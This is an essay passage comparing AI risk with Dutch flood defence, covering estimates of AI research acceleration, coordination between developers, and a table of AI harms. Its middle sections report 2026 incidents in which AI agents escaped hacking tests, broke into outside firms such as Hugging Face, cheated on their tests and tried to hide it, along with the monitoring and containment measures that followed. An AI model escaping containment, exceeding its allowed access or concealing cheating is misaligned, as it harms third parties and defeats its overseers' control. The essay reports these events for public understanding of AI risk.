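Unlike dike engineers, AI developers can change the source of the danger. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and software of its public product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. Some agents in the original incident recognised that the others were doing wrong and refused to join in. Models that reason can adapt, but they can also respond to better training and leave evidence of their plans. OpenAI concluded that its existing monitors, which it had not used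 in those tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into another company.

### Dikes take decades

Dutch planners can set a trigger decades before Lake IJssel stops draining because they know roughly how fast the sea may rise. AI developers have much less time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

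METR's researchers spent eleven weeks on the study, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

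Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, tried to estimate how much faster individual researchers must be working. Better AI comes from larger computers as well as better methods, so to double the overall pace, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, the labour needed rises with the square of the speedup in methods, to four to nine times as much. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten because good ideas are getting harder to find (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). If the acceleration fed on itself, a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls the labour estimate very uncertain, and the extrapolation depends on even more assumptions.

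Even a single doubling in the pace of AI progress would upset a Dutch-style plan. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to prepare, and officials begin when AI seems two years from a dangerous level. If the pace then doubles immediately, AI reaches that level in one year, and the safeguard arrives a year late. If the pace doubles again after six months, AI reaches that level nine months after officials began. Officials would have to begin much earlier, before they could know that the safeguard was necessary.

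Defences against AI risks can also speed up. Dutch builders began widening the Rhine branches twelve years after the evacuation of 1995, while AI companies changed their testing systems within weeks of the incidents of 2026. AI can also help engineers find and repair software flaws. Laws, international agreements and vaccine factories take longer, and a company cannot put them in place on its own.

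### One country or the whole world

A flood in the Betuwe does not drown people in Japan. The Dutch government can therefore protect its population without asking most other countries, and those countries can help if it fails. An AI system, however, can cross borders in seconds, and a biological weapon made with its help could spread worldwide.

The number of developers matters too. Suppose five companies each run a 1% yearly risk of causing a global catastrophe, which makes the total risk about 4.9% a year. If one company cuts its risk to 0.1%, the total falls only to 4.0%, whereas if all five do so, it falls to 0.5%. The careful company bears all the expense and delay of its caution, and its competitors may use the time to overtake it.

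Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) draws the same distinction. One company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but only coordination between companies and governments can prevent what it calls a race to the bottom. Anthropic wants a lawful way to slow the whole field, one that outsiders can verify. Competition also limits what the public learns. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's report to protect information that could speed up other developers.

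Dutch villages that shared a dike ring once had a smaller version of this problem, and national standards, shared costs and inspection eventually solved much of it. This suggests that rivals can cooperate on safety. But the villages had a common government that could force them to cooperate, and AI companies in different countries don't have one.

### The near misses of 1995 and 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from tests of their hacking skills. They reached the internet, gained control of parts of the company's research network and broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data. They were mostly looking for answers to their test. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand agents were involved and that they tried to hide their cheating.

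The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had entered outside systems during similar tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic could initially reach two of the first three organisations affected, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

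At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been misaligned, because they had dismissed strong signs that their targets were real or had attacked recklessly to complete the task. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in these cases, no attempt to hide the evidence and no goal beyond the test.

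The comparison with 1995 is useful but imperfect. The evacuation that year frightened the public even though the main dikes held. The barriers failed in the AI incidents of 2026, but the harm stayed small and few people outside the industry felt it. Dutch engineers could compare the Rhine's flow with the flow their dikes should withstand, but nobody has a similar measure of how close the AI incidents came to something much worse. OpenAI reasonably calls its own incident a "warning shot", because the agents did things that no human had directed and that the company had tried to prevent.

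Both near misses followed warnings that people had not acted on well enough. Dutch officials had known for years that many river dikes were below standard. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was.

The first responses were also alike. The Dutch hurried to strengthen their dikes, and the companies strengthened their containment and monitoring. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It required monitoring of the models' reasoning in more tests, and told staff to stop an activity after a severe alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models until the testers agreed to stricter rules,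 such as checking before each test that the environment was sealed. Both companies gave METR access to investigate.

Lawmakers in Washington used the Hugging Face break-in to promote plans they already had. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. They cited the break-in, but their draft dates from 13 July, before the break-in became public, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Sanders and Casar cited the same incident in September.

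The Kill Switch bill would require developers to report serious incidents only if they happened outside structured testing, so the incident that its sponsors cited might not have qualified. The Dutch took five years to turn their near miss into a national policy of making room for rivers, and it is too early to know whether the incidents of 2026 will lead to anything as lasting.

### Which AI harms resemble floods?

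AI harms vary too much for one comparison to cover them all. The most useful test is whether people can recover and learn before the next event.

| AI harm | Can society recover? | Is there a record to learn from? | How well the flood model fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and ordinary cyberattacks | Yes | A large one | Well, if defenders keep adapting |
| Accidents in hospitals, power grids and other services | Usually | A growing one | Well |
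| A biological attack planned with AI | Probably, after terrible losses | Very little for large attacks | Partly |
| Permanent loss of control to AI | No | Only small warnings | Poorly |

A bank can compare the cost of a fraud safeguard with the losses it prevents, much as the Dutch do with dikes. Accidents in hospitals and power grids fit the comparison with floods even better, because most involve no opponent. Operators can set standards, practise working without AI and repair what fails.

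A biological attack is harder to classify. Vaccines and protective equipment could reduce deaths, and survivors could prepare for another attack, but a society might not tolerate even one. If so, prevention deserves more money than average losses alone would justify. Van Dantzig made a similar adjustment for floods when he doubled the value of what a flood would destroy.

A permanent loss of control can't be averaged over many events, and no later generation can correct it. The break-ins of 2026 do not fit neatly into either group. They did little damage, and people could repair it, as after an ordinary cyberattack. But no one had ordered them, and a more capable system that behaved the same way might do harm that nobody could undo.
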